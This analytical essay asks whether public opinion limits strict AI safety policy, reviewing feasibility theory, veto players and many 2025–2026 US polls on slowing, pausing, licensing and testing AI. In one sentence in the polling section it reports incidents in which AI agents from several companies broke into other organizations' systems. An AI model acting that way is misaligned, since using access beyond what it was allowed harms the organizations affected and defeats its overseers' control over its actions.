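# Public opinion as a limit on which AI safety policies are feasible

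## What would it mean for public opinion to be the binding constraint?

AI safety policy covers the laws, government decisions and company rules meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In polls in many countries, majorities want their governments to regulate AI, and in the United States majorities also want companies to develop it more slowly. Governments and AI companies have mostly adopted milder measures, many of them voluntary. One possible explanation is that the public would reject anything stricter once it saw the drawbacks. Another is that voters care too little about AI to reward or punish politicians over it. It may also be that a president's veto, industry opposition or rivalry between countries stops strict measures whatever voters think. A campaign to persuade the public could achieve a lot if the first explanation is right, but almost nothing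 if the last one is.

The policies under discussion range from promises to outright halts:

- In a slowdown, developers deliberately build more capable AI at a lower pace. A government could cap the computing power that goes into each new frontier model, so that its successor arrives later.
- A pause halts some kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a safety condition. A company might have to stop training models above a certain size for six months, or until it could show that it can reliably shut them down.
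- Under licensing, a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases certain models. An agency would examine the test results for a new frontier model and could refuse to let the company release it.
- Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm. If criminals used a frontier model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the developer. Under a negligence rule it would have to prove that the developer was careless, while under strict liability the developer would pay however careful it had been.
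- Preemption means that a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. If a state required developers to publish safety tests of their frontier models and Congress preempted that law, they could stop publishing them.
- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. A developer might promise to let outside experts test each frontier model before release, and later drop the promise without paying a fine.

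### Political feasibility

Philosophers first treated feasibility as a yes-or-no matter. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) tied it to moral obligation, so that a person ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about. Almost any AI policy passes that test, since nothing in logic or physics prevents a legislature from banning frontier models tomorrow.

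Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, therefore argues for a matter of degree. She defines the feasibility of an outcome O as

SF(O) = P(O | max A),

the probability of the outcome given the best action open to any agent, where an agent can be a person or an organized group. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union is very likely to clear it in time if it tries, and a lone picker has at best a tiny chance. If that tiny chance is above zero, the yes-or-no test counts both as feasible. The graded measure separates them. She also distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the absolute limit of a budget, from soft constraints, which only make success less likely. Economic systems, political institutions and culture supply the soft ones, and public opinion on AI belongs with them.

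Lawford-Smith also asks whether an outcome would last, because one that collapses at once is seldom a success. For legislation, then, political feasibility is the chance that lawmakers would adopt and keep a policy if someone in the legislative process seriously tried to bring that about.

The condition about trying is open to an objection. Suppose a senator never introduces a licensing bill because she would lose her committee seat for it. Under the definition, we judge the bill's feasibility as though she had introduced it. Lawford-Smith intends this, because she does not want people to escape an obligation merely by being unwilling to act. That is a good reason when we are asking what politicians ought to do, but a weaker one when we are asking why they have done so little, since the obstacle may be whatever keeps them from trying.

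### Binding and slack constraints

A policy usually faces several soft constraints at once. A constraint is binding if loosening it would make an infeasible policy feasible, and slack if another constraint would still block the policy.

The terms come from the mathematics of optimization. *Linear Programming Notes VI*, a course handout from the University of California, San Diego, illustrates them with a cafeteria manager who wants the cheapest food that meets every nutritional requirement. If every food with Vitamin C contains an equal amount of Vitamin E, and people need only half as much E as C, then anyone who buys enough Vitamin C gets twice the necessary Vitamin E. The manager would pay nothing for a Vitamin E pill, because the E requirement is slack.

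Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied the idea to economic reform in poor countries. Abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if the country is held back by weak investment demand rather than a shortage of savings. The size of a barrier is therefore a poor guide to how much removing it would achieve. They advise governments to use their limited political capital on the most binding constraints instead of working through a long list of reforms.

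Suppose AI policies are rated for strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete ban on frontier development). The public would accept anything up to 8, the pivotal legislator, whose vote completes a majority, up to 5, and the president up to 2. If all three must agree, the strictest policy they can adopt is set by the lowest limit, the president's 2.

| Situation | Public | Pivotal legislator | President | Strictest rule all accept |
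|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Public becomes more willing | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| President becomes more willing | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| President becomes much more willing | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Legislator and president both want strict rules | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Raising the public's limit from 8 to 9 has no effect on the result, while raising the president's from 2 to 4 doubles it. Raising the president's limit beyond 5 has no further effect, because the legislator's limit then binds. In the last row, the public's limit binds even though public opinion is the same as at the starting point. Whether public opinion is slack therefore also depends on everyone else's position, and can change after an election.

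A closely related concept in political science is the veto player, which *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls a veto player "absorbed" if its position lies between those of the others, in which case adding or removing that player does not change the set of possible outcomes. At the start of the example, the legislator at 5 is absorbed because the president is at 2 and the public is at 8.

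### Public pressure and salience

The example misleadingly gives the public a veto, which voters don't have outside referendums. In a presidential system, the institutional veto players are the president and the chambers of the legislature. Voters limit policy only because politicians fear losing office, and that fear can also lead politicians to accept policies they would otherwise reject.

Suppose the president's limit is a weighted average of what he would choose if left alone (2) and what the public accepts (8), with a weight w on the public:

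president's limit = (1 − w) × 2 + w × 8.

He stops at 2 when w is zero, as before, and at 4 when w is one third. If the public's limit then rises from 8 to 9, his rises only to about 4.3. If the public's limit stays at 8 but w rises to one half, his rises to 5. These numbers are invented too, and real presidents do not decide by averaging. Still, they illustrate how a public that already favors strict rules may move policy further by caring more than by wanting even stricter rules.

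Political scientists call caring in this sense salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or judge politicians, as distinct from which side they take. According to *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003), voting researchers first used the word for the importance that individual voters attach to different issues when they evaluate candidates. In the standard model described in that paper, a voter's regard for a politician falls with the distance between their positions on each issue, multiplied by the issue's weight, and each voter's weights add up to 1. If a voter stands 6 points from the president on AI and 2 points from him on the economy, and the weights are 0.02 for AI and 0.30 for the economy, the disagreement over AI lowers the voter's regard for him by 0.12 and the one over the economy lowers it by 0.60. The economy therefore affects the voter's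 judgment five times as much as AI does, even though the disagreement over AI is three times as large.

The weights have a fixed sum, so AI can gain weight only if something else loses it. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, makes the same point in terms of people's limited time and attention.

Salience is hard to measure. Pollsters have long asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, but Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much an issue matters to people with how far conditions fall short of what they want. Someone who cares deeply about national defense and is content with it will name another problem. The number who name defense can also fall just because the economy has got worse. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) compared answers to that question with answers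 about the most important "issue" and found them strikingly similar. They concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A low share of people naming AI is therefore some evidence of low salience, but it doesn't show how many votes AI could move.

### A veto-proof majority

An American bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, but the president's limit no longer applies if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. If two-thirds of each would accept a rule of strictness 5, the result in the example rises from 2 to 5 with no change in the president's views. In practice, an override needs the votes of members more reluctant than the one who completes a simple majority. If the last member needed would accept at most 3, then 3 is the strictest rule Congress can pass over the president's objection.

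Lawmakers sometimes get around a veto by choosing another route. Tsebelis recalls that President Mitterrand of France refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing majority, which then passed the same measures through parliament as laws, which he could not veto. Supporters of AI rules in the United States can similarly turn to state legislatures, because a president cannot veto a state bill, although federal preemption can close that route.

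### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that mainstream politicians can propose without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, and used it to explain what think tanks are for. Russell (2006), the center's earliest published article on the subject for a general audience, describes an upright yardstick marked with every possible policy on an issue. Only one stretch of it is politically possible at any time, because politicians who stray far from their constituents' ideas risk defeat. On this view, a think tank should try to change what people believe, and legislation will follow.

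Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s no politician there could seriously propose charter schools, but later many could. The lower edge of the window rose too, so it became unwise to campaign for new restrictions on home schooling.

Lehman (2009), then the center's president, stresses that politicians react to the window and rarely move it, and that the most durable policies rest on strong social movements. He cites Prohibition as a policy whose movement was too weak to sustain it.

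The Overton window theory assumes that public opinion is the binding constraint. The examples of school choice and Prohibition illustrate this assumption but do not test whether something else, such as lobbying or a hostile governor, was the binding constraint instead. Lehman himself acknowledges that the window does not describe everything.

Critics within AI policy also complain that the window image makes it easy to forget backlash. People expect a window to open further when they push on it, but an extreme proposal can make its author's allies look unreasonable and leave fewer options than before. Lehman allows that the window can narrow, so the problem is more with the image than with the theory. Backlash can also follow a policy that has already passed. According to adambrown.info's summary of *Public Opinion in America*, the political scientist James Stimson traces swings in the public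 mood to politicians who leave a "zone of acquiescence", so that conservative policies create demand for liberal ones and vice versa. Advocates still disagree about whether radical demands help or hurt moderate ones.

The other complaint is that a single window doesn't account for differences between audiences. A senator's aide, a committee chair and the general electorate each have their own idea of what is extreme. An aide may be more receptive to a far-reaching proposal from someone who knows which committee would have to approve it than to a modest one from someone who doesn't. The worked example therefore has three limits, where the window has one.

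### How opinion could limit policy, and what would show it

Hausmann and colleagues diagnose a slow economy by asking whether growth is low because investments earn poor returns, because investors can't keep those returns, or because finance is expensive. Then they look for evidence that would distinguish these causes. The same procedure suits AI policy, because public opinion can limit policy in three different ways.

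Public opinion may block measures that voters find too strict. Polls would then show support falling as a measure gets stricter or its drawbacks become clear. Agreement with a statement is weak evidence of support, since respondents give up nothing by agreeing. A forced-choice question, which makes people pick between stated alternatives, is better. So is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can see how much each feature affects the choice. Even a clear majority against a measure would not prove that public opinion is the binding constraint. That would take a case in which the legislature and the executive were ready to go further but held back because of voters, such as a sponsor withdrawing a bill after constituents objected, or a referendum failing.

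Politicians can also misjudge what the public will accept. The Mackinac Center describes them as bound by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". If legislators think 30 percent of voters support licensing when 60 percent do, they could block a bill that voters would accept. Surveying both legislators and voters would reveal the gap, and giving legislators better information would do more to close it than a campaign to change voters' minds.

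Opinion may instead be a floor that blocks deregulation, so that politicians who try to weaken or repeal existing safety rules risk losing votes. The evidence would be that party leaders and industry backed an attempt to repeal or preempt safety rules, then dropped or softened it when voters objected. A failed attempt does not by itself show that voters defeated it, because state officials defending their own powers can defeat preemption too. The timing of the failure and the reasons that wavering legislators gave can help show whether voters were responsible. A floor and a ceiling can exist together. Voters in the invented example might refuse anything below 1 and anything above 8, and leave the choice in between to politicians.

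Finally, voters may favor a measure but not push it onto the agenda. In that case the constraint is their lack of attention rather than what they will tolerate. The definition of feasibility handles this case worst, since the bill might well pass if someone tried, but nobody has a reason to try. The evidence would be a popular bill that never gets a hearing and legislators who lose no votes by ignoring it. Stronger evidence would be a bill that starts to move as AI comes to matter more in voters' decisions, while the share who support the bill stays the same. Political scientists disagree about how often majorities get their way, so a bill's popularity alone does little to show what is blocking it. If the bill passes both chambers and the president vetoes it, the president is the binding constraint. Even then, low salience may be part of the cause, because a president risks little with a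 veto that few voters will hold against him.

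## Do Americans want AI development slowed or paused?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 64 percent held that view, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was not fast enough. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast." The poll, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, has a reported margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

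*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the exact wording of this question and four others from 2026. AP-NORC asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) technology in the U.S. is", and offered three endings: "developing too fast," "not developing fast enough" and "developing at about the right place" (presumably a misprint for "pace").

The question about the pace of AI development doesn't mention policy, so someone can answer "too fast" and still oppose any government limit because she distrusts regulators or expects China to pull ahead. People also have different concerns in mind when they answer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A pause on training frontier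 models until developers could prove them controllable would not prevent companies from using those trucks.

Americans' answers differ a lot depending on which measure pollsters ask about. Some pollsters have asked about slowing AI development, some about pausing it until AI is safe, and some about whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

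### Too fast

In 2026, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development. The table compares AP-NORC's result with those from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), three polls that YouGov (2026) ran for The Economist, and a Fox News poll from January.

| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Don't know |
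|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 23–26 | Fox News, from Hendrix | 1,005 registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| Feb. 17–23 | Pew Research Center | U.S. adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| May 9–11 | YouGov | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| May 29–June 1 | YouGov | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Sept. 24–28 | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Oct. 2–5 | YouGov, from Hendrix | 1,381 registered voters | 71% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

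Fox and Pew had both found this majority by the end of February. That was before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had incidents, over the summer and early fall, in which their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, and before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to moderate its pace.

In May, YouGov asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?", and 71 percent of respondents said it was moving too fast. The only other options were that it was moving at the right pace or too slowly, and the question did not ask whether respondents wanted a slowdown. Three weeks later YouGov asked whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly, this time with a "don't know" option, and the share fell to 65 percent. Opinion probably hadn't changed, since 12 percent chose "don't know" and 74 percent of the rest (65 of 88 points) said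 "too quickly".

The lowest figure comes from a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The survey's sponsor might have preferred a higher figure. It was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress. AI also came last among 13 issues the voters said they cared about.

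### Slow down or stop

In two September 2026 polls, most adults wanted American AI companies to slow or stop development. The total was 55 percent in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, in which 12 percent wanted companies to stop, 43 percent to slow down, 37 percent to keep the current pace and 7 percent to speed up. It was 77 percent in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, in which 30 percent wanted companies to stop, 47 percent to slow down, 14 percent to keep the current pace and 5 percent to go faster.

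The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac's two cautious answers were that companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" or should slow down until then, so respondents who chose the current pace were turning down a safety check. CBS gave no reason for slowing down and no date or condition for resuming after a stop. It also asked about AI research and development in general, which includes programs that read X-rays as well as new frontier models. The polls differed in other ways too, so there is no way to tell how many of the 22 points each difference accounts for.

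Neither pollster told respondents how much slower development would be. A cap on computing power would be a slowdown whether it delayed the next frontier model by a month or by five years. Neither question mentioned a law, and someone may want Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily but still vote against a senator who would force them to. Both questions also concerned only American companies, so we can't tell from the answers how many more people would support a slowdown that China had agreed to join.

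### Pause until it is safe

The best-known figure on support for a pause comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which found that 64 percent of adults surveyed supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute is a think tank that organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

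Quinnipiac's option of stopping until safety can be evaluated is also a pause, but only 30 percent chose it. Worry about AI did not fall in the year between the polls, so timing is unlikely to explain the difference. The question format is a more likely explanation. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, respondents rated a pause on its own, from strong support to strong opposition, and could also support several other approaches. Quinnipiac made respondents pick one answer, and many who would accept a pause may have preferred a slowdown.

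A legislator could use either number, depending on the decision. If a pause bill came to a vote, the share of voters who would tolerate a pause would matter most, and 64 percent is the closer estimate, provided those people meant their answer. If the legislator were deciding which bill to write, it would matter more that slowing down was more popular than stopping in both September polls.

The conditions for ending a pause also differ. The pause in Quinnipiac's question would end once safety could be evaluated, even if the tests went badly. A government could meet that condition by setting up a testing agency. Proof of safety is a much higher bar, and a pause that required it might never end.

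In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent of respondents thought that developers should not build "superhuman" AI until they can show it is safe and controllable, or should never build it. This is a separate result from the 64 percent for a pause. For "expert-level" AI, which the survey described as matching skilled people across a wide range of tasks, the corresponding share was 57 percent, made up of 40 percent who wanted to wait for safety and 17 percent who said never.

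### Superintelligence

A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, described as better than people at almost any task, from science to persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

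That is the closest of these results to support for a ban, but people can oppose something without wanting the government to forbid it, as many do with smoking. The share opposed also depends heavily on whether the question allows for development under some conditions. In the firm's 2025 survey, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 82 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed in June 2026 that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. A person who thinks companies will solve the control problem next year could agree with that statement without wanting any delay.

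Few Americans hold the belief that would most obviously justify a ban. When YouGov asked in late May 2026 whether everyone on earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22 percent agreed, 50 percent disagreed and 28 percent were not sure. More people expressed concern in Quinnipiac's September poll, where 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". The two results are compatible because people can be somewhat concerned about a risk they consider small, as people who buy fire insurance are. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

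### Four ways a poll can mislead

Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding proposal out of politeness, haste or lack of a firm view, a tendency survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. The Future of Life Institute's survey illustrates this because it asked the same people about several approaches to AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the three most popular were slow and heavily regulated development, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that of software. New drugs need government approval before sale, but most software doesn't.

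About 73 percent supported the pharmaceutical model, and at least 64 percent supported the software model, since it ranked ahead of the pause. Those shares add up to at least 137 percent, so at least 37 percent of the sample supported both. Some of them may have thought either model would improve on the present, and others were probably just agreeing with whatever they were asked about. Among respondents who knew least about what AI can do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39 percent of that group supported unrestricted development.

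The AI Policy Institute's 82 percent also came from an agree-or-disagree question, and two other statements about human control in that survey drew 84 and 86 percent. Respondents probably did not weigh each proposal separately, since support was nearly the same for an off switch, action by Congress and a halt to smarter-than-human AI. But agreement bias has limits, since half of YouGov's sample rejected a statement in the same format that superintelligence would kill everyone.

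Another problem is who takes part. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from nearly the whole population, for example by dialing random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and YouGov, for instance, advertises on its website that it pays members. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left opt-in polls out of his comparison of surveys about AI. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3 percent agreed.

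One likely cause of such errors is people who click through surveys for the money, and they distort small percentages much more than large ones. Suppose that a tenth of a panel answers yes or no at random. A belief that 3 percent of people hold would then appear as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7 percent, more than double the truth, while a belief that 65 percent hold would appear as 63.5 percent. We should therefore be more wary of the 12 percent who wanted to stop AI development in CBS's poll, which used YouGov's panel, than of YouGov's large majorities for "too fast". With a "don't know" option, YouGov got 65 percent for "too fast" and Pew, using a probability sample, got 63 percent, so the type of sample seems to have mattered little on that question.

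A small margin of error doesn't make a poll better, either. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual formula gives a margin of at most

1.96 × √(0.25 / n).

For AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents, the standard formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of error of 2.1 points. AP-NORC reports 2.9 because weighting a sample to match the population adds uncertainty. Bryson Gillette also weighted its sample, but the 2.2 points it reports for 2,000 respondents is what the formula gives with no allowance for weighting. Its poll is probably less precise than AP-NORC's, even though its stated margin is smaller.

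Sponsors can influence a poll's results through the order of its questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a September 2025 poll for a progressive advocacy group, first asked respondents whether AI could be dangerous, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. The next question was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. People who have just thought about such dangers are more likely to say yes.

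Advocates also describe other people's poll findings in different terms. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and advancing rapidly, and about 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cited that result in a memo under the heading that 80 percent of voters say "Go Slow on AI Development". Careful development may well be slower, but Fox News had not asked those voters whether they wanted to slow it down.

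Many people have not thought much about AI policy. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so Pew often lets respondents say they are not sure. On some questions about a fifth of them do. When a pollster doesn't offer that answer, people without a view have to pick a side or skip the question. This may be why the share of independents who told YouGov that AI was moving too fast fell from 69 percent in early May 2026, when there was no "don't know" option, to 59 percent three weeks later, when there was one. Among Republicans, the share fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

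### When caution has a price

Opponents of a slowdown would publicize its downsides in any serious fight over a bill, and several pollsters have tried to include a downside in the question. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88 percent of Democrats chose to keep the rules, as did 79 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of independents.

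Other polls that mention slower progress have similar results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes the 2025 Axios Harris poll, in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23 percent favored rapid advances. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said they would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

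These majorities are large, but they don't show that people would give up much for safety. Slower development is a sacrifice only for people who want AI to develop quickly. For the 64 percent who told AP-NORC that it is developing too fast, slower progress would be an added benefit. Gallup also didn't specify the rules, so respondents could imagine rules they liked.

Losing to China would be a more serious consequence of slowing down, and poll results on this tradeoff depend on how pollsters present the choice. When Fox polled voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development, while about 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Most voters therefore chose caution even when the question mentioned China, but choosing it did not require them to accept that China would win.

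Napolitan News Service (2026) came closer to making respondents accept a tradeoff. In its online survey of 1,000 registered voters on March 9–10, 2026, 43 percent thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited government regulation, while 33 percent thought it riskier to impose strict regulations that might allow a country like China to take the lead. The other 23 percent weren't sure. Among voters who took a side, the split was about 57 to 43. Even among Republicans, more saw light regulation as the bigger risk (48 percent) than strict regulation.

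Napolitan's 43 percent is 37 points lower than Gallup's 80 percent, but we can't attribute the whole difference to the mention of China. Napolitan also asked about "strict" regulation instead of maintaining existing rules, and about which risk was bigger instead of which policy was better. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample about the same policy and mention China to only one half.

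Polls on the importance of leading in AI don't settle whether Americans want development slowed. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In June 2026, 43 percent told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the country to be the world's leader in AI, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too important or not at all important. AP-NORC asked respondents to rate several goals for government. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competition with China. That ranking favors supporters of a slowdown, but respondents rated each goal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

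It's also unclear how voters would respond to a warning about losing the lead. In Pew's June survey, 36 percent thought China was already more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Someone who believes China is ahead might think the United States has less to lose from slowing down, or might want it to catch up.

Pollsters have tested even less directly whether Americans would accept lost growth and delayed cures. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 70 percent said the same of faster economic growth. Since 64 percent also supported an immediate pause, at least 47 percent must have both supported the pause and considered cures a good reason to develop the technology. But the pollsters did not ask whether people would still want the pause if it meant waiting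 ten more years for a cancer treatment. I expect support would fall a good deal, particularly among people with a sick relative.

### What holds up across wordings

Roser compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. They asked about general attitudes to AI, not the pace of its development, and their questions were quite different, but in all five more people were negative than positive. In Pew's June survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle option. Quinnipiac's March poll offered no middle option, and 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm.

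When polls offered the current pace as an option, no more than 8 percent of respondents wanted AI to develop faster. When respondents had to choose between rapid and careful development, only about a fifth to a quarter chose rapid development. Clear majorities also said AI is moving too fast, in both kinds of sample and under several wordings. The one exception was the poll for Bores's organization, where half said so.

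Support for slowing down AI development is a little less certain, since it ranged from 55 to 77 percent in September 2026 and the questions didn't mention any serious downside. I would still treat it as a real majority, because respondents could have chosen the current pace instead.

Most Americans support a pause only when polls ask about it by itself. When polls also offer a slowdown, most choose that instead. The evidence that majorities oppose superintelligence is weaker, because it comes from a single consulting firm and an advocacy group, and because the question is so far from most people's experience that its wording may affect answers more than usual.

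### Republicans and Democrats

Agreement between the parties looks less durable than the overall majority. In January 2026, 64 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told Fox that AI was moving too quickly. Around the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. When YouGov repeated the question in October, the shares were 82 and 59 percent, so the gap between the parties had grown from 5 points to 23. A week before that October poll, AP-NORC had found a 22-point gap.

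Republicans and Democrats were already divided over slowing AI development. In CBS's September poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of independents wanted companies to slow or stop development, compared with 41 percent of Republicans. Since majorities of Republicans in other polls that fall thought AI was moving too fast, a fair number of them must think so without wanting American companies to slow down. Quinnipiac published no party breakdown for its version of the question.

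The timing suggests that voters were following their leaders. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Democrats attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign. The evidence is not conclusive, because YouGov interviewed adult citizens in the spring and registered voters in October, and results for one party have larger margins of error than those for the whole sample. But if Republicans did take their cue from the president, he can both veto a slowdown and reduce the number of his own voters who would object to the veto.

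## Do Americans support licensing, mandatory testing and liability?

Most Americans support mandatory safety testing of advanced AI models, even when pollsters mention an objection to it. Majorities also want the government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market, although the poll questions include little detail about how licensing would work or what it would cost. Pollsters have asked much less about liability, and their questions don't distinguish strict liability from negligence.

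Many polls ask only about "regulation", which could mean anything from a licensing agency to a rule about labeling fake videos. In a Vanderbilt University poll from March 2026, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Polls on specific safety measures often find more support, perhaps because people who dislike regulation in general still expect companies to test what they sell.

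### Mandatory standards and testing

The most detailed results come from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. In the survey behind its June 2026 report, AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters on opt-in panels to choose between pairs of policies, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The central questions compared three policies:

- Required safeguards: companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control.
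- No regulation: producers of AI models would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- A ban: building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal for the time being, until research proved that they would be safe.

The table also covers four other choices from the survey. The last two columns show how many Democrats and Republicans chose the more popular option. The figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which has the full wording and results by party.

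| More popular option | Less popular option | Result | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | No regulation | 78–8 | 14% | 82% | 77% |
| Required safeguards | Ban | 66–21 | 13% | 64% | 69% |
| Ban | No regulation | 63–17 | 19% | 73% | 56% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65–22 | 14% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62–24 | 14% | 67% | 61% |
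| Formal safety review | Light-touch oversight | 68–20 | 12% | 76% | 64% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69–19 | 12% | 74% | 62% |

The institute reports pairing each option with its strongest objection in most of its policy questions, but the three questions that compared safeguards, a ban and no regulation contained no objections. The description of required safeguards listed dangers they would prevent but no costs, and the description of no regulation listed no benefits, such as faster innovation. The 78–8 result is therefore weak evidence of what voters would give up for safety.

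Several other questions did include an opposing argument. After reading that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, 68 percent of respondents still chose formal review over light-touch oversight. On who should lead on standards, 62 percent still chose the government after reading that AI companies understand the technology best.

The best evidence of support for mandatory testing comes from a survey question about a bill in Congress that would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Respondents read that opponents expected the bill to slow innovation and give the government too much control. Seventy-one percent supported the bill and 13 percent opposed it, with 72 percent support in each party. This is better evidence than a question with no criticism, though one sentence of criticism is much milder than an advertising campaign.

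Sixty-three percent of voters supported a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent did when the alternative was required safeguards. Many of those who chose the ban over no regulation probably wanted some rules and would have preferred milder ones. The institute interprets the result the same way.

The institute also calls party differences negligible and reports that the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, but its toplines show a gap of 17 points on the choice between a ban and no regulation. With roughly 350 people in each party, a gap of less than about 10 points could be due to chance, so the survey is good evidence that the parties agreed on testing but not that they agreed on everything. The survey also came before the party gap over the pace of AI widened in the fall. Support for required review also varied by age, with only half of voters under 35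 preferring it to voluntary review.

Other polls also find large majorities for testing. In May 2026, ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favors regulation, asked 750 Republican voters how to oversee advanced AI. Seventy-one percent wanted the law to require independent security testing, even though they could instead choose voluntary testing by companies (17 percent) or no testing standards (12 percent).

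The polling company Verasight got higher figures in June 2026 with a question that mentioned no drawbacks. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89 percent wanted companies to publish safety-test results. The published results counted everyone as either supporting or opposing each measure, so some of the support probably came from people without a view.

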